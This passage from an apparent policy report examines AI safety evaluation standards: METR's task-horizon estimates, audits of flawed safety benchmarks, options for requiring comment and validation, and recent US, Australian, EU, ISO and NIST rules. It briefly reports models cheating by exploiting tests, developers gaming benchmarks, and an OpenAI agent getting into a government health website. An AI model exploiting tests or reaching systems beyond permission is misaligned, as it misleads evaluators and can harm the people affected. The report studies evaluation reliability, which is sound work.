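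How cheating is scored can affect an estimate far more than the shape of the curve does. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. For GPT-5.4, the same scoring choice had changed the estimate by a factor of about two. Commenters with only the text of a draft could probably have asked whether a right answer counts if the model got it by exploiting the test, but they couldn't have predicted how large the effect would be.

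Published tools would be expected to expose the penalty on β, because a statistician could see it in the code. METR's openness attracted plenty of outside scrutiny. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models were in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a developer could improve its result by training on similar work. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the public data, and a statistician who works with METR replied that he had recently built a similar model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised METR's use of working times from a small and unrepresentative group of people. But METR hasn't said who discovered the penalty, so outside readers can't be credited with finding it.

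### What checks of safety tests have found

Researchers have also checked individual items in some safety tests. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues did this for several bias benchmarks and catalogued their faults. Three more recent studies instead examine how safety benchmarks are designed, how they rank models and how their developers maintain them.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and judged that 170, or 81 per cent, tested only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance. Only 72 explained which risks they left out. Most of the benchmarks, 166, used a simple pass rate as their main or only score, which gives a rude joke and bomb-making instructions the same weight if both count as failures. Thirty-six distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those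 gave a good reason for their choice of levels.

A test with these design weaknesses is limited but not necessarily wrong. The counts also depend on judgement, since people could disagree about whether a risk is already "known". But these are the faults that public comment would be most likely to expose, because a reader could spot most of them in a description of the benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how often users make such requests. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones. But sexual requests were more than 100 times as common, so on these figures the model would comply with about 800 sexual requests for every one about self-harm. The estimate does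 not account for severity, and one successful request about self-harm could easily do more damage than many sexual ones.

The paper appears to contain a mistake in this calculation. It gives results of about 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but its own inputs give about 0.0015 and 0.0090. The two results may have been swapped, although even then they don't match exactly. The mistake doesn't affect the general argument, and readers can easily find it with a calculator because the paper lists the refusal rates and frequencies beside the results.

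Desai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether safety benchmarks measure the properties they are named after. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the required answer format had distorted the results. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks of the same capability usually gave similar rankings, but benchmarks of the same safety property often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. A customer who picked the safest model on one refusal benchmark might therefore find it near the bottom of another.

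BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning at least as much as bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, so a new model could look fairer just because it is better at reading comprehension.

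Some safety tests did well. Scores on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmless requests, were strongly and inversely related to scores on refusal benchmarks, as their designers intended. A model that refuses more dangerous requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones.

The study covers only automatically scored benchmarks in which the model gives a single reply, so it doesn't apply to long simulations of sabotage or hacking. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of bias. The analysis also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which can raise scores on many tests at once. The main findings held in separate analyses of older and newer models.

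A commenter might have suspected BBQ's problem after reading one question, but would have needed results from many models to show that it affected the rankings. Independent validation was therefore the condition most likely to expose the problem. Because the full data are public, a developer could validate the next benchmark without many resources by running it on some of the same models and checking which existing tests its results resemble.

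Even a well-validated test can go out of date. Of the five safety benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published, because model developers might train on the prompts as soon as anyone shared them. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to, mainly because updates take time and money and they had little reason to think anyone would benefit. These are the developers' own accounts, so they may overstate how well they maintained their benchmarks.

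The developers also differed on how to treat disagreement between human graders. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so his team held group discussions and several rounds of grading to bring them closer together. Another thought a benchmark should record the disagreement, since people in different cultures may recognise different stereotypes. Validators could measure how often graders agree, but they couldn't decide which approach is right. That choice depends partly on values, so public comment is better suited to it. A standard would also need a date for its next review, because none of the three conditions deals with ageing if a body applies it only once.

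### Earlier reviews and the auditors' own interests

Experts had already reviewed two of the faulty tests. Three engineers had looked at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had vetted the problems in FrontierMath. The organisations behind the tests arranged these reviews themselves, so the cases don't show that independent validation fails, only that having experts read the tasks isn't enough. The later audits had resources the first reviewers lacked, including records of how strong models failed and AI systems that could help find faults. A standards body should probably repeat its validation whenever much stronger models appear, even if the test hasn't changed.

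Most of the audits also came from an organisation with a stake in the test. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, used it to score its own models and then audited it. It also reports its models' results on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI paid for and has partial access to, and METR corrected its own method. This doesn't make the findings wrong. OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had seen answers in training, even though this was unlikely to help its reputation, and OpenAI and Epoch AI could afford a kind of review that few outsiders could. The audits are good evidence that checking is worthwhile, but they give little reason to think outsiders would do it better.

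A stake in the result can still influence which cases an auditor examines. In the first audit, OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model had trouble solving. That works well for finding tests that are too strict, but it is likely to miss lax tests because a model usually passes them. In the second audit, the engineers named lax tests as the main fault more than twice as often as OpenAI's agents did.

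In a safety test, checking only the answers that a grader flags could hide the most dangerous errors. The automatic grader in the invented test marked 12 of 400 answers about poisonous gas as usable and missed another 12 that were also usable. A company checking whether the grader had treated its model unfairly would read the 12 flagged answers, find that all of them were usable, and conclude that the grader worked. If it also read 100 of the other 388 answers, chosen at random, it could expect to find about three of the missed ones. A standard could require every auditor, including the company itself, to read such a sample.

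## Whether the three conditions should be compulsory before adoption

OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR all found faults in tests that people were already using. One response would be to make the three conditions compulsory, so that nobody could issue or rely on an evaluation standard before it met them. This rule would prevent some mistakes, but it would also take time and money, and it might delay some useful tests or prevent their release.

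### The argument for a requirement

The case for compulsion rests on four premises:

1. Evaluation standards decide which models companies release and what the law requires of them, or soon will.
2. Faults in a standard are harder to correct once people rely on it.
3. Public comment, published tools and independent validation find faults that a standard's authors miss.
4. Too few organisations meet the conditions voluntarily.

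Even if all four are true, they show only that a requirement would do some good. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on the delay and expense it causes.

Standards have less influence today than the argument assumes, though their legal weight is growing. California enacted two laws on AI assessment in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Under the second, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. An earlier draft of that law would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

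Many planned duties also depend on tests that nobody has written yet. The European standards meant to support the AI Act are late. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not exist.

A more serious objection is that a rule covering only published standards would miss companies' internal tests, and might encourage companies to keep more of their tests private. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to release decisions, so that a company giving any test as its reason for releasing a model would have to show that the test met the conditions.

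History gives some support to the second premise, about correcting faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that early choices about design and governance can shape a technology for a long time, citing the early internet. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG six years after the generator's back door was publicly demonstrated. AI tests have often been easier to correct. Epoch AI, for example, released its corrected mathematics problems about a month after it announced the errors.

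But nobody's legal position depended on those problems. In the invented test of 400 requests about poisonous gas, a corrected grader would raise the model's score from 3 to 6 per cent, above the company's limit of 4 per cent. The company would have to withdraw a product it was already selling, and the hospital that bought it would need another chatbot. Both would have a reason to argue that the old grader was good enough. Tests with a pass mark are therefore likely to be the hardest to correct, and a requirement makes most sense for them.

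There is good evidence that the conditions find faults, but an organisation can meet a condition without getting its benefit. NIST held a public consultation on Dual_EC_DRBG and kept the generator anyway. Audit laws can fail in a similar way. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, who directs the organisation's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside assessments could become a "checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and clear responsibilities. A good requirement would therefore specify results as well as steps. The body adopting the standard would have to publish a reply to each objection, the test's measured error rate and, for every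 fault the validators found, either a correction or a reason for not making one.

The last premise is truer of some conditions than others. NIST already asks for comments on its AI drafts, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code. Companies are less open. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, and six major ones scored zero on disclosing information about their models. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks that same year, so a company can evidently promise more without disclosing much. Independent validation seems to be the rarest condition, since Navaie found that none of ten papers cited an outside check of its main claim. Requiring validation would make the most difference, but it is also the slowest condition to meet.

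### What delay costs

AI models improve quickly, so a test can become outdated while people are still checking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. Over a delay of d months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(d/4). That is about 1.4 times during a 60-day comment period and 8 times during a year-long process. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

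| Time before adoption | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |

Suppose the hardest tasks in a draft test of hacking skill take a person eight hours, and the best model has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour when the draft comes out. METR's formula from the previous section, with β set to 1 for simplicity, gives that model an 11 per cent chance of success on those tasks. The best model would have a horizon of 1.4 hours and a 15 per cent chance after a 60-day comment period, and a horizon of eight hours and a 50 per cent chance after a year.

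The test would lose little of its usefulness during the comment period, so speed is a poor reason to skip public comment. A year of validation is harder to defend because, although the test would still contain some difficult tasks, much of the validation evidence would come from models far weaker than those being tested by then. A grader that worked well on short, clumsy attempts might not work on long, skilful ones, and newer models might be better at recognising the test.

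Toxicology's pace would be too slow for AI safety evaluation standards. At the same doubling time, task length would grow about 4,000 times in the roughly four years that the mouse allergy test took to go from panel review to international adoption. That number is too large to take literally, but such a wait would be too long at any plausible doubling time.

A body can save time by running comment and validation at the same time. If comment takes two months and validation takes four, doing one after the other takes six months, during which task length grows by a factor of 2.8. Running them together takes four months, during which task length doubles. But a good comment may lead the body to change the scoring, and the validators would then have to repeat some of their work.

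There are several reasons to doubt these numbers. The choice of analysis alone can more than double METR's estimate for a single model, a difference equal to more than four months of growth. Errors in the method can also affect the trend. And being able to complete tasks eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

Task length measures a model's capability, while the invented test measures its willingness to help. That willingness could rise, fall or stay the same as the model becomes able to complete longer tasks. The argument from delay is therefore stronger for tests of skills such as hacking than for tests of refusal. But refusal tests can also become outdated when users find new ways to phrase a request or developers train models on the old ones.

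### Other objections

Delay matters more when people have nothing reliable to use in the meantime, which is often the case. An unvalidated test may then be better than none. Suppose the invented test's grader misses half of the usable answers, and three models give usable help on 2, 6 and 20 per cent of the requests. The measured rates would be 1, 3 and 10 per cent. With a limit of 4 per cent, the third model would fail, but the second would wrongly pass. If the company would otherwise have released all three, using even this faulty test would prevent the most dangerous release.

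But the company might have been more careful without a test. If it had planned to hold the middle model back until chemists had read some of its answers, a reassuring score of 3 per cent could lead it to skip that step. Whether a weak test is better than none depends on what people would have done without it, which is usually hard to know.

One way to keep most of the benefit is to let a high score on an unvalidated test stop a release until the company investigates, but not let a low score justify a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues would place a similar limit on evidence too secret for anyone to review. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flags harmless answers would hold back safe models. The company could contest such a result by showing the answers to an independent chemist, which is much quicker than validating the whole test.

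Another objection is that small bodies can't afford to comply. ARC Prize's highest-scoring Astra run on its standard harness cost about $26,000. If a safety test cost as much per run, three teams running it five times each would spend about $390,000 on a single model, excluding staff. A university group would probably give up, leaving only governments and large companies to write standards.

The duty should fall on whoever relies on the test. The university team could publish its 400 requests and its results as it does now, and a company that wanted to base releases on them would have to arrange and pay for validation, ideally through a common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. The authors' own duties could be light. Under the plan that Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote for the NeurIPS conference, most authors would spend a few minutes on a screening question, while those who made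 safety claims about advanced models might spend several hours listing their claims and evidence.

Large companies could also use a compulsory procedure to block a standard they disliked. If a standards body has to answer every objection, a company could send it 1,000. At an hour per reply, one employee would need 25 working weeks to answer them. The body can limit the delay by answering similar objections together and setting a date for its decision. It should have to give commenters its reasons, but it should not need their agreement. Even then, a company that could keep using its own private test until the decision would gain from every month of delay.

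Some tests have to stay secret, so a law imposing the three conditions would have to allow sealed review of hazardous material. Companies might then call ordinary material hazardous to avoid scrutiny. In the NeurIPS plan, reviewers would check whether the material was sensitive and could order its release if it was not. The conference could reject a paper whose authors had claimed secrecy in bad faith. A standards body would need similar powers, or the exception could gradually cover most tests.

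### Four ways to design a requirement

The simplest design is to require all three conditions before any adoption. In the running example, the company could not use the test in release decisions until the comment period and the validation were over. Validators would probably find that the grader missed half of the usable answers, which would stop the company from wrongly clearing a model that gave usable help on 6 per cent of the requests. But during those months the company would make release decisions some other way, perhaps with a worse test. The rule would also do little about customers who rely on a test informally.

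A more flexible design would add conditions as the standard is used for more consequential decisions. The university team could publish its paper without meeting any of them. A group of evaluators would have to hold a public consultation and publish the tools before issuing the shared protocol, except for the hazardous grading instructions, which would undergo sealed review. A hospital could then put the protocol in a contract, knowing that nobody had validated it. Independent teams would have to validate the protocol before the company used a score to justify a release or a government wrote the test into law.

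The weakness of this design is that a test can become important without anyone deciding that it should. For example, one hospital's contract might become the model for a thousand others. Clear labels would help people notice when this happens. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, already uses badges to distinguish research materials that are available, reviewed or validated. A shared protocol could carry a similar label on its first page, and anyone who quoted a score could be required to quote the label too.

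Provisional adoption would let people use a test at once, but the approval would expire after a fixed period, such as a year. Before issuing the protocol, the body could have a chemist read 100 of the answers that the grader did not flag. If three were usable, the body could estimate that the grader was missing about half of the usable answers and lower the provisional limit from 4 to 2 per cent. The company would then have to hold back the model that scored 3 per cent. If full validation confirmed this estimate, the body could correct the grader and restore the limit of 4 per cent, and the model would still fail with a score of 6 per cent. If the chemist's sample was misleading and the grader was accurate, the company would have held back an acceptable model for up to a year.

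This design also removes most of the incentive for a company to obstruct the process, because delaying the final decision would keep it under the stricter provisional limit for longer. The main danger is that the body renews the provisional standard every year and never validates it. Allowing only one renewal would help, provided that the release rule also covers what happens when a standard lapses. Otherwise the company could treat the lapse as permission to release anything.

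The remaining option is to adopt a standard urgently and review it afterwards. International trade rules contain a similar exception for urgent problems. Suppose someone discovers a way of phrasing requests that makes most models explain how to produce the gas. Waiting 60 days to add that phrasing to the test would be hard to justify, so the body adds it the same week and asks for comments afterwards. An urgent standard could stay in force until somebody persuades the body to remove it, which took years with Dual_EC_DRBG, so it also needs an expiry date.

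Conditions that get stricter as the stakes rise, combined with a provisional period, seem better than a single rule for every test. Public comment and published tools are quick enough to require before a body issues any shared protocol. Independent validation should be compulsory before a low score can justify a release, but an unvalidated test could still be used to block one. A provisional period of at most a year would suit capability tests, which would probably need revision by then anyway. The exact limits are a matter of judgement and would need to differ between tests of a fast-moving skill, such as hacking, and tests of whether a model refuses requests.

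### What current law requires

Governments have recently paid much more attention to outside scrutiny of AI companies than to scrutiny of the tests. Apart from the voluntary White House accord, the main measures of 2026 in the United States and Australia are these:

| Measure | Status | Outside testing of models | Scrutiny of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Requires an audit of the company | Relies on general auditing standards |
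| California SB 813 | Enacted | Voluntary | Assessors submit their methods to a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, with registration from 2029 | Does not require it | Auditors explain any claims about accuracy |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Assessors review the largest developers | A federal official approves assessors' methods |
| Cantwell framework | Proposal | Independent experts and government test models | NIST would write the standards |
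| Australian plan | Announced in November 2026 | Companies must allow it | Not yet settled |

Illinois has the firmest duty among the enacted laws. The state House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. From 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work.

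This is an audit of a company, not a test of a model or a validation of a test. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the poisonous-gas test as promised and acted on the score of 3 per cent, without learning that the grader was wrong. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in AI safety. A good auditor might therefore notice the grader's error, but finding it is not the auditor's main task.

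California's SB 813 deals more directly with methods. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private assessors with proven expertise in AI risk. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. Once designated, they must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising their methods, but they may redact it to protect trade secrets or public safety. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups would give outsiders some influence over the criteria, but they are not a public consultation on each test, and SB 813 does not require anyone to rerun or validate an applicant's benchmarks.

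Developers also don't have to hire one of these assessors, because the framework is voluntary, according to a California State Senate press release. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write and publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the change but still called a framework specific to California premature. BSA is partly right, because a state would struggle to judge assessors' methods while so few of those methods have been validated. But that is also a reason to start paying for validation rather than wait.

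AB 1405 comes closest to mentioning validation. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must register. Auditors who register must describe the basis for any claims they make about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their protocols, and the state will publish the description, apart from trade secrets. Auditors would have to explain how they knew the invented test's grader was accurate only if they claimed it was. The law also bars auditors from evaluating work they did for the company, but this rule doesn't cover tests they wrote themselves.

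The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine outside assessment with some review of methods. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, says that large developers would need an annual audit and that federally licensed assessors would review the very largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

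To get a licence, an assessor would have to submit a plan containing its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could form expert panels to advise on the decision. The general rules for licences and assessments would go through the usual federal process of publishing a proposed rule and taking public comments. The public could therefore comment on the minimum requirements for assessments, but the licensing provisions do not give it the right to comment on each assessor's tests.

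An official could also find a plan adequate just by reading it. In the running example, the Under Secretary might approve the 400 requests and the grading instructions without anyone checking the grader against a chemist's judgement. The bill does give assessors a reason to check their own methods, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved too dangerous, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This incentive is useful, but it works only after a test has failed.

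Full validation would be hard to fit into the bill's timetable. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, during which task length would grow about 2.8 times if it doubled every four months. Assessors would still have to apply after that. Requiring a year of validation for every benchmark would greatly delay the first assessments, so a provisional licence with a fixed date for validation would suit this bill better than a strict requirement at the start.

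Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on 7 October. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for independent audits before companies release covered models. NIST would write the standards and, given its usual practice, would probably invite public comment. The published outline gives much more detail on who would test the models than on who would check the tests.

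Australia's government announced a plan for compulsory AI safety duties on 10 November, the same day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies that make the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The plan had no draft law or starting date when it was announced, and Piper Alderman lists what the evaluation duty would involve among the open questions. The government plans to consult before settling the details, so it could still decide which tests evaluators may use and who must validate them.

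## How formal standards organisations and NIST meet the conditions

California's AB 1405 and the EU AI Act both rely on standards that other organisations write, so those organisations' own rules largely determine whether a standard goes through public comment and outside validation and whether its tools are published. Formal standards bodies have detailed rules on comment and voting, most of which are much older than modern AI. Their rules on tools and validation are far less detailed.

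### General rules on comment and consensus

The most widely shared rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Code of Good Practice, an annex to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, is meant to stop countries from using standards to shut out foreign goods. Standards bodies can choose to accept the Code, and those that have include CEN, CENELEC and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US organisations that write standards.

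A body that accepts the Code must announce each draft and allow at least 60 days for comments before it adopts the standard. It can shorten this period if an urgent problem of safety, health or the environment arises or threatens to arise. It must supply the draft to any interested party who asks, although it may charge a fee, and it must take the comments into account. It has to reply only to comments that arrive through another standards body that has accepted the Code, and only if that body asks for a reply. So a chemist who wrote in by herself about the grader in the invented test of 400 requests could not insist on an answer.

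In the United States, Circular A-119 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be illegal or impractical. To qualify as a consensus body, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of its participants, follow due process, offer appeals and decide by consensus. Due process includes enough time to study drafts and access to other participants' objections. Consensus means general agreement, so a body can approve a standard even if some members still object.

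ANSI's Essential Requirements turn similar principles into a procedure. Public review lasts 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how easily people can get the draft. The organisation writing the standard must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. For safety standards, no single interest group, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats on the voting committee. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal. Of these three sets of rules, ANSI's come closest to full public comment. But the reply goes to the objector, so a hospital considering the standard might never see it.

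None of the three requires a body to publish test software or to try out a test before approving it. This is understandable because they also apply to standards that contain no test, such as those for screw threads and vocabulary. But a standards body can add such a requirement itself. ASTM International, best known for tests of materials such as steel and cement, requires each test method to include a statement of its precision and bias. The precision figures normally come from a trial in at least six laboratories. ASTM will publish a new method with a temporary statement based on one laboratory's results, but it expects the committee to complete the trial within about five years.

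ASTM's rule is a working example of provisional adoption in a consensus body. A body that writes AI standards could copy it with a shorter deadline, because five years would be much too long for an AI test.

### A testing standard at ISO and the IEC

To make the shared protocol an international standard, the evaluators behind it would need a national standards body or another authorised proposer to take it to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42's members are national bodies, which normally have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal. If enough of them support it and agree to take part, a working group of experts writes the text. The national bodies then have at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, 12 weeks to vote and comment on an enquiry draft, and eight weeks to vote on a final draft.

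These steps would take 40 weeks even if writing and revising the text took no time. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow almost fivefold in that period. Committees can skip some of the steps, but they also spend many months on drafting, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years.

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters were 30 participating members, a draft would fail with 22 votes for and 8 against, but pass with 23 for and 7 against. Members who vote against must give technical reasons, which the committee must consider. But because the vote measures support, a draft could still pass by 29 votes to 1 even if the one country opposed had found a real fault in the grader.

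Members of the public comment through their national body. The British body, BSI, lets anyone read and comment on drafts online for free. In the United States, ANSI announces the enquiry drafts, and the committee INCITS/AI, whose members pay an annual fee, settles the American position. Someone whose country takes no part in SC 42 may have no practical way to comment. SC 42 records its response to each comment in a table, which normally circulates only among its members. ISO and the IEC therefore collect outside objections more systematically than most AI developers do, but outsiders see little of how those objections are handled.

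Reading the finished standard usually costs money, often between 100 and 200 Swiss francs for a document of this kind. The fee covers the text, but ISO and the IEC have no general rule that a committee must also release the tasks, the grader or the harness. A committee could therefore standardise the protocol without giving buyers everything they need to run it.

The joint drafting rules of ISO and the IEC direct committees to write test methods in line with accepted principles of measurement, including validation and estimates of uncertainty, and provide for a statement of the method's accuracy. But they don't require a trial in several laboratories before the vote. ISO publishes the standard method for such trials, ISO 5725, but lets each committee decide whether to hold one.

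The main international work on AI testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which SC 42 writes with the subcommittee on software testing. NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (March 2026) lists the series among the projects NIST contributes to and mentions two parts on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO and the IEC published another part, an overview of how to test AI systems, in 2025.

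That overview is a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC use when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard isn't possible. It needs a two-thirds vote in the committee but doesn't have to go through the enquiry stage, when the public can usually comment. This is a sensible way to publish quickly in a changing field, but readers who see "ISO" on the cover may assume that the document has had the same scrutiny as a full standard.

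### European standards for the AI Act

In Europe, the main committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. National standards bodies send delegates to it and vote on its drafts. European associations for consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups can take part but cannot vote.

In May 2023 the European Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until the end of April 2025 to write standards supporting the AI Act. The request covers the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and includes risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't cover the duty in Article 55 to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. JTC 21's standards may therefore determine how a bank tests its loan software, but not how OpenAI or Google tests a new model for dangerous skills.

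JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The measures let a standard go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual formal vote on the final text. The boards also gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts from the committee to complete before the enquiry. The first of the AI Act standards, on quality management, reached public enquiry at the end of October.

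The faster route keeps the public enquiry, which normally lasts 12 weeks, and the national bodies' vote that ends it. The Commission must still check a standard against the law before it publishes the reference that gives the standard legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can later formally object to the standard, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict the reference.

The fast route omits the vote on the text as revised after comments. Suppose a draft test allows one attempt per request and sets a limit of 4 per cent. Someone points out in the enquiry that real users try again, so the committee changes the test to ten attempts but forgets to change the limit. A model with a 3 per cent chance of giving usable help on each attempt would then score about 26 per cent and fail, though the committee had meant it to pass. Under the usual procedure, the national bodies would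 have one more chance to notice the mistake before publication, but on the fast route the committee would have to notice it alone.

This seems an acceptable risk for a standard on paperwork, but less so for a test with a pass mark, where a small change can reverse the result. Skipping the formal vote also saves only about two months, and the standards were already six months late when the boards acted. Most of the delay came from drafting, so using the small expert group could save more time than skipping the vote. But it also removes more of the discussion, because a few people settle points that the wider committee would otherwise have debated before the public saw the text. CEN and CENELEC could partly make up for this by publishing their answers to the comments with the final standard.

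In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason when it proposed a delay. The postponement weakens the case for skipping the final vote. If a standard came out at the end of 2026, companies would still have nearly a year before the first of the new dates, and CEN and CENELEC could use two months of that for the vote.

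That would also be enough time to run a small trial of any test method in the standards. Neither the usual European procedure nor the faster one requires such a trial.

### NIST's framework for AI testing

NIST's "zero drafts" project connects its own voluntary guidance with formal standards. NIST writes a preliminary standard with public help, then submits it to a formal standards organisation as a proposal.

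The project began in March 2025 in response to repeated complaints from people who wanted AI standards quickly, but also wanted contributions from many kinds of experts who don't usually take part in standardisation. Each goal makes the other harder to achieve. NIST therefore consults widely at the start, so that the formal committee receives a thorough draft and can agree on it sooner. NIST publishes an outline, then a full draft, which it revises after further comments.

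One of the pilot's two topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) gave the original topic as "methods and metrics" for TEVV, but it had broadened to a general framework by the time NIST published the outline. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) explains that methods are changing too fast for a standard to prescribe them, and moves its summary of specific methods to an appendix.

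This seems inconsistent with NIST's own priorities. In the March slides, NIST places TEVV methods and metrics among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. It places test datasets one group lower, among topics that need more scientific work first. The two positions are compatible if "ready" means ready for agreement on terms and general procedure. But the framework would give the evaluators with the 400 requests little help in deciding whether their requests or their grader were any good.

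The framework could still help indirectly. The NIST outline proposes defining the validity and reliability of a testing approach, and measurement error, and discussing each in detail. It also states that evaluation results hold only for a limited time and are often probabilities. If those ideas are included in an international standard, a company that reported a single score of 3 per cent with no margin of error would find it harder to claim that it followed accepted practice.

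The outline uses "validation" in a different sense from the third condition. It takes its definition from ISO 9000, a quality management standard, under which validation checks that a product or service meets the requirements for its intended use. A hospital that tried a chatbot on its own patients' questions would be validating the chatbot in this sense, but it would not meet the third condition, which requires the test itself to be validated.

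NIST (2025) invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and promised to consider later ones for later versions. Submissions become part of the public record, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document, but it did not promise to answer every comment. NIST also collects views through listening sessions run by outside organisations, a working group on standards coordination and its own AI consortium (Dunietz, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*). These bring in people who would never write a formal letter, but outsiders will find spoken suggestions harder to trace than written ones.

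The project aims to save time, but progress has been slow. At the end of July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for comments, NIST still listed only the outline for the testing framework. The pilot's other topic, public documentation of models and datasets, was the first to reach a full draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Comments on that draft are open until 16 September.

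When a full draft on testing appears, NIST intends to consult on it and then submit the result to INCITS/AI, which can propose it to SC 42. The usual ISO and IEC stages would follow. NIST expects to have no more influence there than any other contributor to a national body, and SC 42 could change the text or decline the project. Someone who persuaded NIST to add a rule on checking automatic graders might therefore have to make the same case again through a national body.

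### The draft guidance on benchmarks

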